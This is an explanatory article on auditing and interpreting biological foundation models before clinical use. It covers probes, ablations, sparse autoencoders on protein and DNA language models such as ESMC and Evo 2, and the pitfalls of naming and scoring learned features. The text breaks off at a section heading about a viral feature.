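# Interpretability and Auditing of Biological Foundation Models Before Clinical Use

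## What biological foundation models are and what an audit of one asks

Biological foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad biological data, such as protein sequences, DNA, measurements of gene activity or images of tissue, and then adapted to many narrower tasks. The approach comes from language processing, where it produced the models behind chatbots. It suits biology because sequencing machines and microscopes produce data far faster than laboratories can interpret it. Some of these models have begun to inform diagnosis and genetic testing. An audit examines a model's internals and results for evidence of whether doctors and patients can rely on it for a stated purpose.

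### Five kinds of model

A protein language model takes in a string of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, each written as one of 20 letters. For any position, it gives a probability for each possible amino acid. A current example is ESMC, which the non-profit research organisation Biohub (2026) trained on about 2.8 billion sequences from across all of life and released in May.

A DNA language model does the same with the four letters of DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, predicts each letter from those before it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that Evo 2 was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes. The *Nature* paper *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces it as a biological foundation model.

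Models of gene regulation also take in DNA, but they predict what a laboratory would measure in a cell that carried it, such as how active a gene is or how the cell cuts and rejoins the gene's RNA copy. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome accepts up to 1 million letters at a time, according to Google's *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease*, and simultaneously predicts 5,930 human or 1,128 mouse signals, according to Nature Asia. Its training data came mostly from whole tissues and cell lines, which blur the differences between cell types. DeepMind announced a successor on 11 November 2026. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents the new model as a bridge between single-cell biology and human genetics. The new model's training data include more than 100 million profiles of individual cells from 68 tissues, as ABC Color reports in *Google presenta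 una versión mejorada de su IA* (2026).

A single-cell model takes in a list of each gene's activity in one cell. It outputs estimates for genes hidden from the list and a numerical summary of the cell, which researchers use to sort cells by type or state. Geneformer, which Christina Theodoris and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes as input a ranking of the cell's genes by activity.

Pathology image models work from a digital scan of a stained slice of tissue. Software cuts the scan into small tiles, and the model produces a numerical summary of each tile or of the whole slide. A developer then trains a classifier on these summaries to estimate, for example, the probability that a slide contains tumour. Microsoft and the US health system Providence released one pathology image model, Prov-GigaPath, in 2024.

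### From pretraining to a task

The first training step, pretraining, needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the data. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes the procedure for ESM-2, a predecessor of ESMC. The training program hides about 15% of the amino acids in a sequence, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. Predicting them well requires more than knowing how often each amino acid occurs. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change at one position tends to accompany a change at the other in related proteins, so the visible amino acids carry information about three-dimensional shape. Models trained this way recover contact maps, which record the pairs of amino acids that lie close together. AlphaGenome is instead trained to predict laboratory measurements, so its outputs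 are usable predictions from the start.

The model passes a sequence through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the input. A small version of ESM-2 computes 320 numbers per amino acid, so a protein of 200 amino acids yields 64,000 numbers at a single layer. The largest ESMC model has 6 billion adjustable parameters and 80 layers, according to Biohub's *ESMC 600M*.

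An embedding is a set of activations used as a summary of a sequence, cell or image and passed to another program. The software behind Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* returns the final layer's activations by default and every layer's on request. A user might average a layer's activations over all positions to get one list of numbers for the whole protein.

Developers can adapt a pretrained model in two main ways. They can fine-tune it, which changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of the new task, or they can leave it unchanged (frozen) and train a second program on its embeddings. Biohub's ESMFold2, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from the embeddings of a frozen ESMC. This matters to auditors because many products can share one frozen model's embeddings, and a flaw in those embeddings can affect every product.

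### Where the models touch patients

A person's DNA may differ from the standard reference genome at about 4 million places, and each difference is called a variant. In a patient with an undiagnosed rare disease, one of these variants may be the cause. Google describes how a researcher can discard the common variants and rank the rest, which may still number in the hundreds or thousands, by a single AlphaGenome score of likely impact. Laura Covill, a research fellow at the Broad Institute, used this score on unsolved cases. In one case, she found a high-scoring variant in a gene linked to neurodevelopmental disorders, which helped solve the case. This account comes from AlphaGenome's developer and does not include the number of cases in which a high score did not help find the cause.

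For a blood test, a model takes in measurements, such as the levels of many proteins or the activity of genes in white blood cells, and outputs a probability of disease. For a tissue slide, a model may mark suspicious regions for a pathologist or estimate how aggressive a tumour is.

Drug discovery is further from patient care than interpreting variants or slides, where a wrong call can go straight into a patient's record. Google expects AlphaGenome to help companies identify therapeutic targets, the molecules a drug should act on. Biohub started from five targets that cancer and immunology researchers already knew and used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to them. Depending on the target, 36 to 88% of the compact designs and 15 to 29% of the antibody-derived designs bound in laboratory experiments. The designs that failed used up some laboratory time and material.

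Researchers use a model's output to choose the next experiment, which can expose an error. In clinical use, the output contributes to a decision about an identified person, often with no experiment to check it first, and medical-device law may apply. Developers of several prominent sequence models intend them for research. ABC Color reports that AlphaGenome and AlphaGenome 2 are for research only and that neither has been validated or approved for clinical or diagnostic use. Scientific American notes that AlphaGenome's results are hard to apply to individuals. Biohub's *Genomics research for all* also limits VariantFormer, a model that works from a person's own genetic makeup, to research.

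Research use can still easily become clinical use. Covill's work was research, but it helped explain a patient's illness. Google advises AlphaGenome users to weigh its predictions alongside other evidence, and DeepMind is still looking for better ways to measure the confidence of each prediction.

### The three questions

Hassan, Anžel and colleagues, in *A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk*, a review that *Trends in Genetics* published in September 2026, ask whether the predictions of biological foundation models reflect biological mechanisms or only superficial correlations. An audit can break that concern into three questions:

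1. What information does the model hold?
2. What does it use for this prediction?
3. Does that hold for the patients it will meet?

Accuracy on a test set is not enough to answer any of these questions fully. In an invented example, a laboratory wants to detect a blood cancer from gene activity in blood cells. It passes each sample through a single-cell model and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. The test set contains 100 patients with the cancer and 100 healthy volunteers. Because the patients gave blood at distant clinics, 90 of their samples were stored overnight, compared with 10 of the volunteers' samples. Cells in storage switch on stress genes. A classifier that responds only to those genes flags 90 patients and 10 volunteers, so it gets 180 of 200 samples right, an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that responds to the cancer itself could easily be no more accurate.

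If a hospital that processes all its blood within an hour adopts the classifier that depends on storage, no sample will show stress and the test will flag nobody. If 5 of every 100 people tested have the cancer, accuracy will rise to 95% even though the test misses every case. We also can't tell from the original 90% accuracy whether the embeddings contain any signal of the cancer. If they do, a better classifier could fix the test. Otherwise, the laboratory needs a different model.

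Storage is a confounder in this example: something that varies together with the disease label in the data but is not the disease.

Many studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in five of the six possible patient-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Calling everyone healthy does not raise AUROC, so the storage classifier's AUROC falls to 0.5 at the new hospital. But its AUROC on the original test set is 0.90, so neither AUROC nor accuracy reveals the problem there.

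Auditors therefore need other tools. For the first question, they can use a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. The laboratory in the example could train one probe to detect overnight storage from the embeddings and another to predict the diagnosis using only fresh samples, then test both on samples not used in training. Researchers widely use probes to study protein models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites probing studies that tested for biological properties of single amino acids and whole proteins.

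A successful probe doesn't answer the second question, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use for a given output. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) makes the same point about attention, the mechanism many of these networks use to combine information from different positions. Even where attention captures a biologically relevant relation, the model may not use it when generating a protein. An auditor can test for use more directly with an ablation, which removes or zeroes a component of the model to see whether the output changes. If deleting the stress signal from the embeddings makes the classifier stop flagging most of the 90 patients, it was relying on storage.

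Attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its influence on a prediction, offer another way to answer the same question. Hunklinger and Ferruz describe a well-known image recognition result in which a tag in the corner of a picture influenced the prediction more than the picture's content did, and they suggest looking for similar biases in protein models. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) reports that inspection has already exposed spurious correlations and shortcuts in general and clinical language models, though mostly after training.

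Answering the third question requires data from other patients. Hassan and colleagues report that embeddings from Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA language model, lose 23% accuracy on rare tumour types that were absent from pretraining, and that models trained mainly on European genomes perform 18 to 41% worse on South Asian regulatory elements, the stretches of DNA that control genes. Polygenic risk scores, an older tool that adds up the small effects of many variants, can also lose 15 to 20% of their predictive accuracy when researchers apply scores developed in European groups to African groups, and larger datasets have not closed the gap. The review draws these figures from separate studies of different tasks, so their sizes can't be compared. In each case, a test set that resembled the training data would have hidden the loss.

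### Inspecting a model whose input nobody can read

An auditor of a chatbot can read the prompt, judge whether the answer follows from it and notice when an irrelevant phrase changes the result. The auditor can also ask the chatbot for its reasons, although the reply may misdescribe what produced the answer. Neither is possible with a model such as Evo 2 or ESMC, which takes in a string of letters with no meaning to the eye and outputs probabilities or activations. Žiga Avsec, who oversees genomics research at Google DeepMind, told Google that scientists can read all 3 billion letter pairs of human DNA but do not yet understand what they mean, particularly in the non-coding regions that help to regulate genes. According to Nature Asia, those regions contain around 98% of genetic changes. An auditor who swaps one letter there usually cannot tell from reading the sequence whether the prediction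 should change.

Laboratory annotations partly make up for this. Biologists have measured which amino acids touch in many folded proteins, where other molecules bind and which sites a cell modifies chemically, and an auditor can compare a model's internals with those records. Hunklinger and Ferruz describe one such comparison by Vig and colleagues, who checked every layer of several protein models. Attention matched the measured contacts most strongly in the deepest layers and matched binding sites across most layers, but only a few of the models' attention units matched chemical modifications. Biohub applied the idea on a larger scale by training a sparse autoencoder on ESMC. This type of network rewrites a model's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. An automated pipeline then described about 16,000 dictionary items by matching them to entries in protein databases.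 Auditors of chatbots have no comparable measurements for most of the ideas in a text.

However, the annotation databases describe the biology, not the model's computation. Hunklinger and Ferruz note that no ground truth exists for how a model reaches a decision, that different explanation methods can give conflicting results, and that a method may describe that process incorrectly even when the model has learned a real biological pattern. They recommend comparing several methods. The databases also have large gaps, and Biohub acknowledges that much of the biology in its atlas of 6.8 billion proteins is unannotated. A dictionary item that matches no annotation may reflect undiscovered biology or an artefact of the training data, and distinguishing between them requires a new experiment or a search through those data.

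## Protein language models: splitting activations into readable features

A neuron is one position in the list of activations that a protein language model computes for each amino acid, or residue. Researchers can rarely tell what a neuron represents by the simplest method, which is to collect the proteins on which its value is high and look for what they share. This is because a single neuron may respond to zinc-binding sites, to one type of helix and to an unrelated family of bacterial enzymes. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

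The usual explanation is superposition. Biology has many more concepts than a layer has neurons, so the network represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts apply to any one residue. A sparse autoencoder uses this sparsity to separate the patterns. In an example from MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the autoencoder spreads the information in 480 neurons over about 20,000 units, called features, so that a property encoded across several neurons can have its own feature.

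### How a sparse autoencoder works

Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, give the common form of the method as two equations:

h = σ(Ex + b_enc)

x̂ = Dh + b_dec

Here x is the activation of one residue. The encoder E is a matrix of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x gives each feature a score, b_enc shifts the scores, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The result, h, lists the strength of every feature. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's pattern across the neurons. The decoder scales each pattern by its feature's strength, then sums the patterns and a constant b_dec to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the language model and uses no concept labels.

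Training reduces the reconstruction loss, ‖x̂ − x‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its approximation. This loss alone gives no reason to use few features, so developers add a constraint. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two. The older one is a sparsity penalty, which changes the loss to

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ sets how heavily they count. Top-K drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest scores for each residue. A third option, BatchTopK, applies the same quota to a whole batch. With K at 64 and 1,000 residues in the batch, it keeps the 64,000 largest scores wherever they fall, so a residue in a busy catalytic site might keep 90 features and one in a plain loop 40.

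In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features: "binds zinc" with the pattern (1, 0), "lies in a membrane" with (0, 1) and "belongs to a helix" with (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows are the same three patterns, and both constants are zero. One residue has the activation (1.2, 1.6). The first neuron's value is ambiguous on its own, because 1.2 could come from zinc binding at strength 1.2 or from a helix at strength 2. The encoder scores zinc at 1.2, membrane at 1.6 and helix at 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. Top-K with K = 1 keeps only the helix, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the original activation exactly.

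A sparsity penalty leads to almost the same answer. Zinc at 1.2 plus membrane at 1.6 would also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but those strengths add up to 2.8, against 2 for the helix alone. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the helix, so training favours the helix. Unlike Top-K, the penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain. A helix at 1.95 has a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the 0.20 at the correct value of 2.

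Suppose a second residue has the activation (2, 0.5), with zinc at 2 and membrane at 0.5. Top-K with K = 1 keeps zinc and returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.25, about 6% of the activation's squared length of 4.25, but the reconstruction has lost the membrane signal.

### From ESM-2 to ESMC

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on the layers of ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with known biology. These features covered up to 143 concepts, such as binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. They used the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, and had Anthropic's chatbot Claude write descriptions of features, according to a review on PREreview. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reuses their architecture and expands 320 numbers per residue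 into 10,240 features. If Simon and Zou also used 10,240 features per layer, about a quarter of those in their best layer correlated strongly with known biology.

Etowah Adams and colleagues built a second set of autoencoders, InterProt, on the intermediate layers of ESM-2. They presented the work, which includes a public viewer, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their preprint, *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), reports that many features activate strongly only on particular protein families. A feature that activates on the catalytic site of one enzyme family may therefore represent either catalysis or just membership in that family.

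In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) looked for features in single residues and in summaries of whole proteins. They compared the features with Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where in the cell they do it, and used Claude to describe the features automatically. MIT called this the first use of sparse autoencoders on protein language models, although Simon and Zou's preprint appeared the year before.

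The 2026 work on ESMC is much larger. Biohub's main dictionary expands the 2,560 numbers that the 6-billion-parameter model computes per residue at layer 60 of 80 into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active at each residue. Biohub chose this layer because activations three-quarters of the way through a model often transfer best to other tasks, according to its *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that Biohub used GPT-5 to generate its automated feature descriptions. They count 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for ligand-binding sites and 2,254 for domains, which are the largest categories, and 1,189 for catalytic function.

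Biohub also publishes a formula for ranking the features in a protein. It divides a feature's strength by its highest value in a large protein database, then multiplies the result by log(N/f), where N is the number of proteins in the database and f is the number in which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active in one protein in 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, and one active in half the proteins gets 0.7. The weighting helps biologists find what is distinctive about a protein, but it could mislead an auditor, because a feature that reflects an artefact in much of the data would rank low.

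### How a feature gets its name

One way to name a feature is to compare it with a database such as Swiss-Prot, whose curators record the known sites and functions of proteins. In the procedure that Migliorini and colleagues take from Simon and Zou, the researcher rescales the feature's strength to run from 0 to 1 and picks a threshold above which it counts as "on". Precision is the share of "on" residues that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated residues on which the feature is on. F1 combines them as

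F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only when both are high. The researcher chooses the threshold and the best feature for each concept on one set of proteins and reports the score on another.

Suppose a feature is active at 100 residues, 80 of them in annotated zinc fingers, which are small folds held together by a zinc ion. The database has 400 zinc-finger residues in all, so precision is 0.8, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32, a poor match. But those 400 residues make up 20 zinc fingers, and the feature is active somewhere in 18 of them. If the researcher calculates recall over whole zinc fingers instead of residues, recall rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.85.

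The way recall is counted has a large effect on the results. Migliorini and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins bound to other molecules. At one layer, 29.1% of concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when recall counted residues, and 53.2% did when it counted whole complexes. For single neurons in ESM-2's last layer, the figures were 0.8% and 19.7%. Features did far better than neurons by either count, but the two came from different models, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

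An F1 cut-off also needs to be compared with chance. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* reports that, for whole-protein labels, the median F1 on shuffled data was about 0.5. Gaps in the database distort the score too, because a feature that correctly detects an unrecorded zinc site is counted as producing a false positive. Matching features to labels can also make a feature that detects a protein family look like one that detects the family's function.

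*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins, compares autoencoder features with Swiss-Prot annotations on 100,000 proteins. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, 64 active at a time. For the one trained on the activations that ESMC supplies to RumiFold, 21.3% of the active dictionary features received a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary used as a control for chance. But only 37 of 179 domain and motif concepts had a dedicated feature, along with 17 of 141 binding-site concepts and 7 of 69 active-site concepts. An auditor of a variant classifier would particularly want to find active sites, because one wrong amino acid there can disable an enzyme.

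The other way to name a feature is to have a language model describe it. A researcher gives the model examples on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and has it propose what separates them. To test the description, the researcher gives it to a language model along with proteins not used to write it, has the model predict where the feature will be active, and compares the predictions with the real values.

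This can cover concepts that no database entry names, but the result depends on which proteins are held out for the test. If a feature fires only on zinc sites in one bacterial family and the test set contains no other zinc-binding proteins, the overly broad description "binds zinc" will pass. Descriptions also rely on what scientists have already published about the example proteins, and a description of the whole protein may not explain why the feature fires on four particular residues. A label can fail on new data too. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, tested a feature that Evo 2's developers had linked to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and found that it fired cleanly in some genomes and noisily in others.

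GPT-5 described all 16,384 of Biohub's features, while RumiFold's database rule labelled about a fifth of the features in another dictionary of the same size. This difference suggests that an auditor should ask for a description's held-out score before relying on it. The difference doesn't measure GPT-5's error rate, because the two methods were applied to different dictionaries.

### Does the dictionary belong to the model?

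The set of features depends partly on the auditor's choices. In the invented example, a dictionary with room for only the zinc and membrane patterns would reconstruct the helix residue perfectly, as zinc at 1.2 plus membrane at 1.6. Both readings would be wrong, and the loss would not reveal the error. Biohub describes a milder version in real dictionaries. A small dictionary may have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub offers sizes from 8,192 to 131,072 and values of K from 16 to 512, and no setting is the correct one.

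The dictionary an autoencoder learns can also depend on the random seed, because training starts from random weights and the loss doesn't guarantee that two runs will learn the same features. An auditor can train several autoencoders with different seeds and put more trust in features that recur, though a recurring feature can still be mislabeled.

Matryoshka autoencoders address the problem of size by nesting groups of features. Their loss trains a small first group to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages the first group to learn broad concepts and the later groups to learn finer ones. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the design to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and found that it matched or exceeded the penalty and Top-K versions on language modelling and structure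 prediction. Nesting keeps several levels of detail in one dictionary, but it does not ensure that different training runs learn the same features.

### What reconstruction loses

An autoencoder's features cannot contain more information about a residue than the activation they were computed from, and they usually contain less. One of the RumiFold autoencoders left 9% of the variance unexplained on held-out proteins. Even a small overall error can remove a concept entirely, as happened to the membrane signal in the invented example, and the lost information could include the confounder an auditor is looking for.

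Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations on text models that support this. In the first, across 113 tasks, classifiers trained to detect known concepts did no better with autoencoder features than with raw activations. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving autoencoders lower priority. An auditor who already suspects a particular confounder, such as overnight storage of blood samples, should therefore start with a classifier trained on the raw activations.

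The comparison is less complete for protein models. Hu and colleagues used ESMC's features to predict the reaction type of 974 microbial enzymes, choosing among 161 types. A simple classifier that received only the names of each protein's 64 strongest features was right 78.9% of the time. BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known protein, scored 80.5%, and a classifier based on three-letter fragments of the sequence scored 57.3%. When the feature classifier also received the features' strengths, its accuracy rose to 85.6%. For the 123 enzymes for which BLASTp found no relative, the feature classifier's top five guesses included the correct type 62.1% of the time.

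The features clearly retain much information about function. But these baselines do not include a classifier trained on ESMC's raw activations, so we can't tell from this test whether the dictionary improved on those activations. Single features also provided little information about function. GPT-5 described the most informative one for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, in terms of their characteristic catalytic site. By Hu and colleagues' figures, knowing that feature's value removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about an enzyme's class.

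### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from testing sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Probes detect concepts well, but someone has to name each concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate concepts, and a researcher can then pick out the ones that predict an outcome. Peng and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to find biases and spurious correlations that nobody thought to test for.

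Their "unknown" concept is one that the researcher could not specify in advance but may recognise on sight. Overnight storage is an example, because an auditor who never considered it might still understand a feature that tracks stress genes. Undiscovered biology does not fit this definition, since no one has a name for it yet. Protein dictionaries contain features of both kinds, and the naming methods are biased towards concepts already in the databases.

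Geometric annotation extends those methods by using shape instead of recorded function. The geometric study used AlphaFold's predicted structures to describe the 21 residues around each position with 44 measurements, such as how the chain bends and how many contacts it makes. It then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements where a feature is active. In the fourth layer of the smallest ESM-2, 93% of features had a statistically significant link to geometry, compared with 61% for residue-level database labels. Most of the links were weak. The study scored prediction by the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance is about 0.01 because a feature is active on about 1% of residues. About 82% of the geometrically annotated features in that layer scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6.

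The method was more useful for refining names. Four features shared the database label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but in one protein they activated on different parts of the domain, and the method distinguished them by geometry. It also works on unannotated proteins from environmental samples. Using one model's predicted structures to interpret another model is somewhat circular, as the researchers acknowledge, and they checked only a small subset against structures measured in the laboratory.

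A different reply is to put the names in before training. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, object that ordinary features still mix several concepts. They reserve a feature for each concept in an annotated dataset and leave the rest free. Their loss has three parts:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ_annot L_annot + λ_axiom L_axiom

The second term penalises wrong predictions of the annotations, and the third penalises violations of known relations, such as one protein function being a subtype of another. Each reserved feature must point in the same direction as the part of the network that predicts its concept. Liu and colleagues report that their method predicts protein function better than ordinary autoencoders do and reconstructs activations accurately.

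The gain has a drawback for auditing, because a strong reserved feature is partly a product of a rule that Liu and colleagues added. Reconstruction tended to rely on the free features, so they required a concept's reserved feature to be at least as strong as the average free one whenever the predictor gave that concept a probability above 0.5. Like a successful probe, a strong reserved feature shows that a concept can be recovered from the activations, but only for concepts that someone chose to annotate.

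### Presence and use

Like anything a probe finds, a stable, well-named feature may still play no part in the prediction an auditor cares about. Some variants of the method come closer to describing the model's computation. Gujral and colleagues also used a transcoder, which predicts a later layer's output from an earlier layer. Biohub has released dictionaries for both the activations and what each layer adds to them.

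The direct test is to change a feature and observe the output. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raised chosen features in the smallest ESM-2 and steered the sequences it generated towards zinc-finger domains. This shows that raising a feature can change the model's output, but not that its ordinary predictions depend on that feature. Ablation, which removes a feature, is closer to what an auditor needs. In the geometric study, removing one contact-related feature lowered the model's predicted contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart. That result concerns the contact map of a very small model, so a clinical classifier built on a larger one would need its own ablations.

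## DNA language models: features that revealed contaminated training data

Sparse autoencoders work the same way on DNA language models as on protein models, but on DNA models they have also exposed a fault in the training data. One model had a feature that matched a piece of viral DNA, although the developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data. Researchers traced the match to contaminated public databases. This result is easier to judge by comparison with Evo 2, whose features are documented in more detail.

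### What Evo 2 learned from

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes OpenGenome2, a training set of 8.84 trillion DNA letters. About 7 trillion letters come from 15,032 genomes of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. Another 357 billion come from bacteria and archaea, and 854 billion from metagenomes, which are bulk sequences of all the DNA in a sample of material such as seawater or gut contents. The preprint spent about a year in peer review, according to Stanford Engineering's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology*.

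As a safety measure, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, from its training data but kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. To check the exclusion, they tested the model on the excluded viruses' genomes and found that it predicted the letters poorly. They also compared its scores with 18 sets of laboratory measurements on proteins from viruses that infect humans and found no correlation. Both checks average over long genomes or many mutations, so neither would be likely to detect one short viral fragment left in the data by accident.

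### Finding features in Evo 2 and checking them

The interpretability company Goodfire trained the autoencoder with the Arc Institute. The autoencoder expands the 4,096 numbers that the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 computes per letter at layer 26 of 32 into 32,768 features, with an average of 64 active at each letter. *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the team chose this layer because it had the most interesting biological features on an initial inspection. Half of the 1 billion letters in its training sample came from bacteria and archaea, and half from gene-rich regions of 16 eukaryotic species. The autoencoder may therefore lack features for human DNA far from any gene, even if Evo 2 represents that DNA well.

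To find a feature for a known concept, the team used what they call contrastive feature search. They ran the model on sequences with and without the concept and ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two sets. With 32,768 candidates, some will rank high by chance, so the checks that follow matter more than the search itself.

#### Exons and introns

Most human genes alternate between exons, which remain in the finished RNA copy, and introns, which the cell cuts out. Brixi and colleagues searched 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1 and scored each feature with the sum

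Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

where fᵢ is the feature's strength at letter i, and mᵢ is 1 if the letter belongs to the concept and 0 if it does not. Activity inside the concept counts once and activity outside counts against the feature three times. A feature that fires at strength 1 on 90 exon letters and 10 others scores 90 − 30 = 60. One that fires on 150 exon letters and 60 others scores −30.

The team inspected the best candidates by eye and chose one feature each for coding sequence, introns, exon starts and exon ends. They calculated precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes. For the exon-start feature, they counted the first 25 letters of an exon as correct, a window they chose after seeing where the feature fires. The wide window raises the feature's F1, but the feature does not locate the boundary exactly. For the exon-end feature, they used a stricter standard and counted only the last letter.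 The difference matters in genetic testing because a change of one letter at a boundary can disrupt how the cell cuts the RNA.

The features also recovered the pattern of exons and introns in a gene from the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. However, Evo 2 was trained on the genome of the African elephant, and the exon positions used to check the mammoth gene also came from the elephant. The test shows that the features carry over to a close relative of a species in the training data, but it provides little evidence about whether they work on unfamiliar genomes.

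The team separated selection from testing more strictly when it searched for damaging mutations. It introduced artificial mutations into human genes and looked for features that respond to frameshifts, which shift the three-letter reading frame, and to premature stop signals, but not to milder changes. It selected one feature on 100 sequences, examined its pattern on another 100 and measured its accuracy on 500 more.

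#### Transcription-factor motifs

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short DNA patterns, called motifs, and turn genes up or down. The team had no list of these proteins' target sites to search with. They ran Evo 2 on 1,000 human promoters, the regions just before genes, and collected the 31 DNA letters around each place where a feature was active. They discarded the least varied quarter of these windows, which removes many simple repeats, and calculated how often each letter occurred at each position in the rest. They then ranked the patterns, inspected them by eye, compared the best with a database of known motifs, and found close resemblances.

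The manually selected examples show that some features resemble motifs, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. A motif also only marks where a transcription factor could bind, and in any given cell most factors leave many of their motifs unbound.

#### Prophages

A prophage is the DNA of a bacteriophage that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. The team took 100 bacterial and archaeal genomes in which the program geNomad had marked prophages and chose the feature whose activity differed most between prophages and the surrounding DNA. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, this feature fired on known prophages. It also fired on CRISPR spacers, snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections.

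Evo 2 might have memorised the viral snippets (spacers), or it might have learned that DNA between such repeats usually comes from viruses. The team scrambled the letters of every spacer to test this. The feature fired as before, which supports the second explanation. But a feature labelled "prophage" can therefore fire on random letters with no viral DNA.

*LAMBDA*, the benchmark that found this feature noisy in some genomes, tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature had a Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect prediction, 0 is chance) of 0.636, and a classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings had 0.680. geNomad, a conventional program whose annotations had guided the original search, scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature came close to the classifier without being trained to detect prophages, but a laboratory that needs to find them would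 still do better with geNomad.

### Fifty-five genomic concepts

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, uses a benchmark of human genome annotations to test how much of the genome's known biology a dictionary covers, which hand-picked examples cannot show. Its main case is Evo 2. Features were more interpretable than raw embeddings on 42 of 55 concept evaluations (76%), and F1 exceeded 0.7 in 26 of those 42.

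An F1 of 0.7 is strong evidence that a feature tracks a rare element such as an exon boundary, but weak evidence for something as common as an intron. A feature that fires on every letter has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of letters that belong to the concept. Its F1 is therefore about 0.67 (2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5) for a concept that covers half the letters, but only about 0.02 for one that covers 1%. Even for a rare element, precision and recall of 0.7 each would mean that three in ten detections are false and that the feature misses three in ten real sites.

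F1 also depends on the threshold at which a feature counts as active. Brixi and colleagues counted their exon features as active at any non-zero value. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025), which applied the method to the small model HyenaDNA, set the threshold at 0.15 and labelled each letter of human chromosome 14 by whether it lay in a known motif. F1 scores from studies with such different rules are not comparable.

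On the other 13 concepts, the features had no advantage over the raw embeddings. This may be because a concept already lines up with a single neuron, which leaves the autoencoder nothing to improve, or because the autoencoder dropped the concept or split it among many features. The model may also not represent the concept at all, in which case both methods do badly. A probe trained on the full activations can distinguish this last case from the others, because it will succeed if the information is present in any accessible form.

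The benchmark also found that autoencoders recovered human features better when trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA. A concept may therefore be missing from a dictionary because of the autoencoder's training sequences, even if the model represents it.

### A viral feature in a model trained without viruses

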